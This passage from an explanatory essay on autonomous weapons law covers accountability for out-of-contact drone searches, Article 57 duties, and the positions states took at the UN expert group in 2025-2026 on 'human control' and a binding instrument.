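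Staff also change over during a long flight. By Tuesday evening a different officer is on duty, and she didn't choose the profile or the box. The British manual Sari cites assigns the Article 57 duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. The new officer has no such discretion because she can't reach the drone, and the officer who did have it may be asleep.

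A signed directive would help by recording who authorised the search, for how long and on what assumptions, although it couldn't make unforeseeable events predictable. Devitt suggests that reviewers could examine it after an incident. They would see whom to question, and might find that the staff never discussed what would happen if the enemy surrendered.

Governments disagree about whether existing law leaves accountability gaps. According to ThePrint, the expert group's chair said in March 2026 that some want new rules to close these supposed gaps, since the law places obligations on states and individuals rather than machines. Russia and the United States, among others, argued that existing law was enough.

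### What states said about control after launch

Delegates spent part of the September 2025 session debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025). Sari reports that several delegations found the phrase too vague and doubted that it reflected existing law. The June 2026 draft kept the idea but added that it didn't imply constant direct human control, and that the right amount of control would depend on the operation and the weapon.

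According to Sari, this could mean either that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable as long as it produces lawful attacks, or that a person must always perform some tasks. The draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which fits both readings. A person could just be answerable for a system that does much of the assessing, or could assess every strike in advance, as the ICRC wants.

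The United States, which refused the term "human control" in March 2026, objects to any fixed threshold. The Lieber Institute illustrates the American position with a defence against drones in a high-threat area, which may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city. The argument is fair for the defensive weapon, which has seconds to react. It is much weaker for a two-day search, where people have time to decide but cannot contact the drone.

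The drafts also contained more concrete measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final session, asked states to keep two: an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. The silent search drone meets the first because its target profile and time limit stay fixed, but this offers little protection as its surroundings change. It fails the second once it is out of contact, unless a timer that shuts it down counts as neutralising it.

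The group's September report kept the principle that lawful use requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch noted. Turkey, which rejected any demand for constant direct control, recorded its understanding that these words set no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also pointed out that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I. Article 57 therefore doesn't bind it as a treaty rule, though Sari regards the article's duty to verify targets as customary law, which applies more widely.

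At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Taken literally, Austria's position would rule out any search by a drone that nobody can contact. Russia's position would let each government decide how long such a search could last.

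None of these statements gives a number of hours. The mine treaty's negotiators could set limits of 30 and 120 days because they had agreed to write binding rules, and states haven't yet agreed to do that for autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the review conference a month later did not order immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, and that the ICRC regretted this. The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol within its new two-year mandate.
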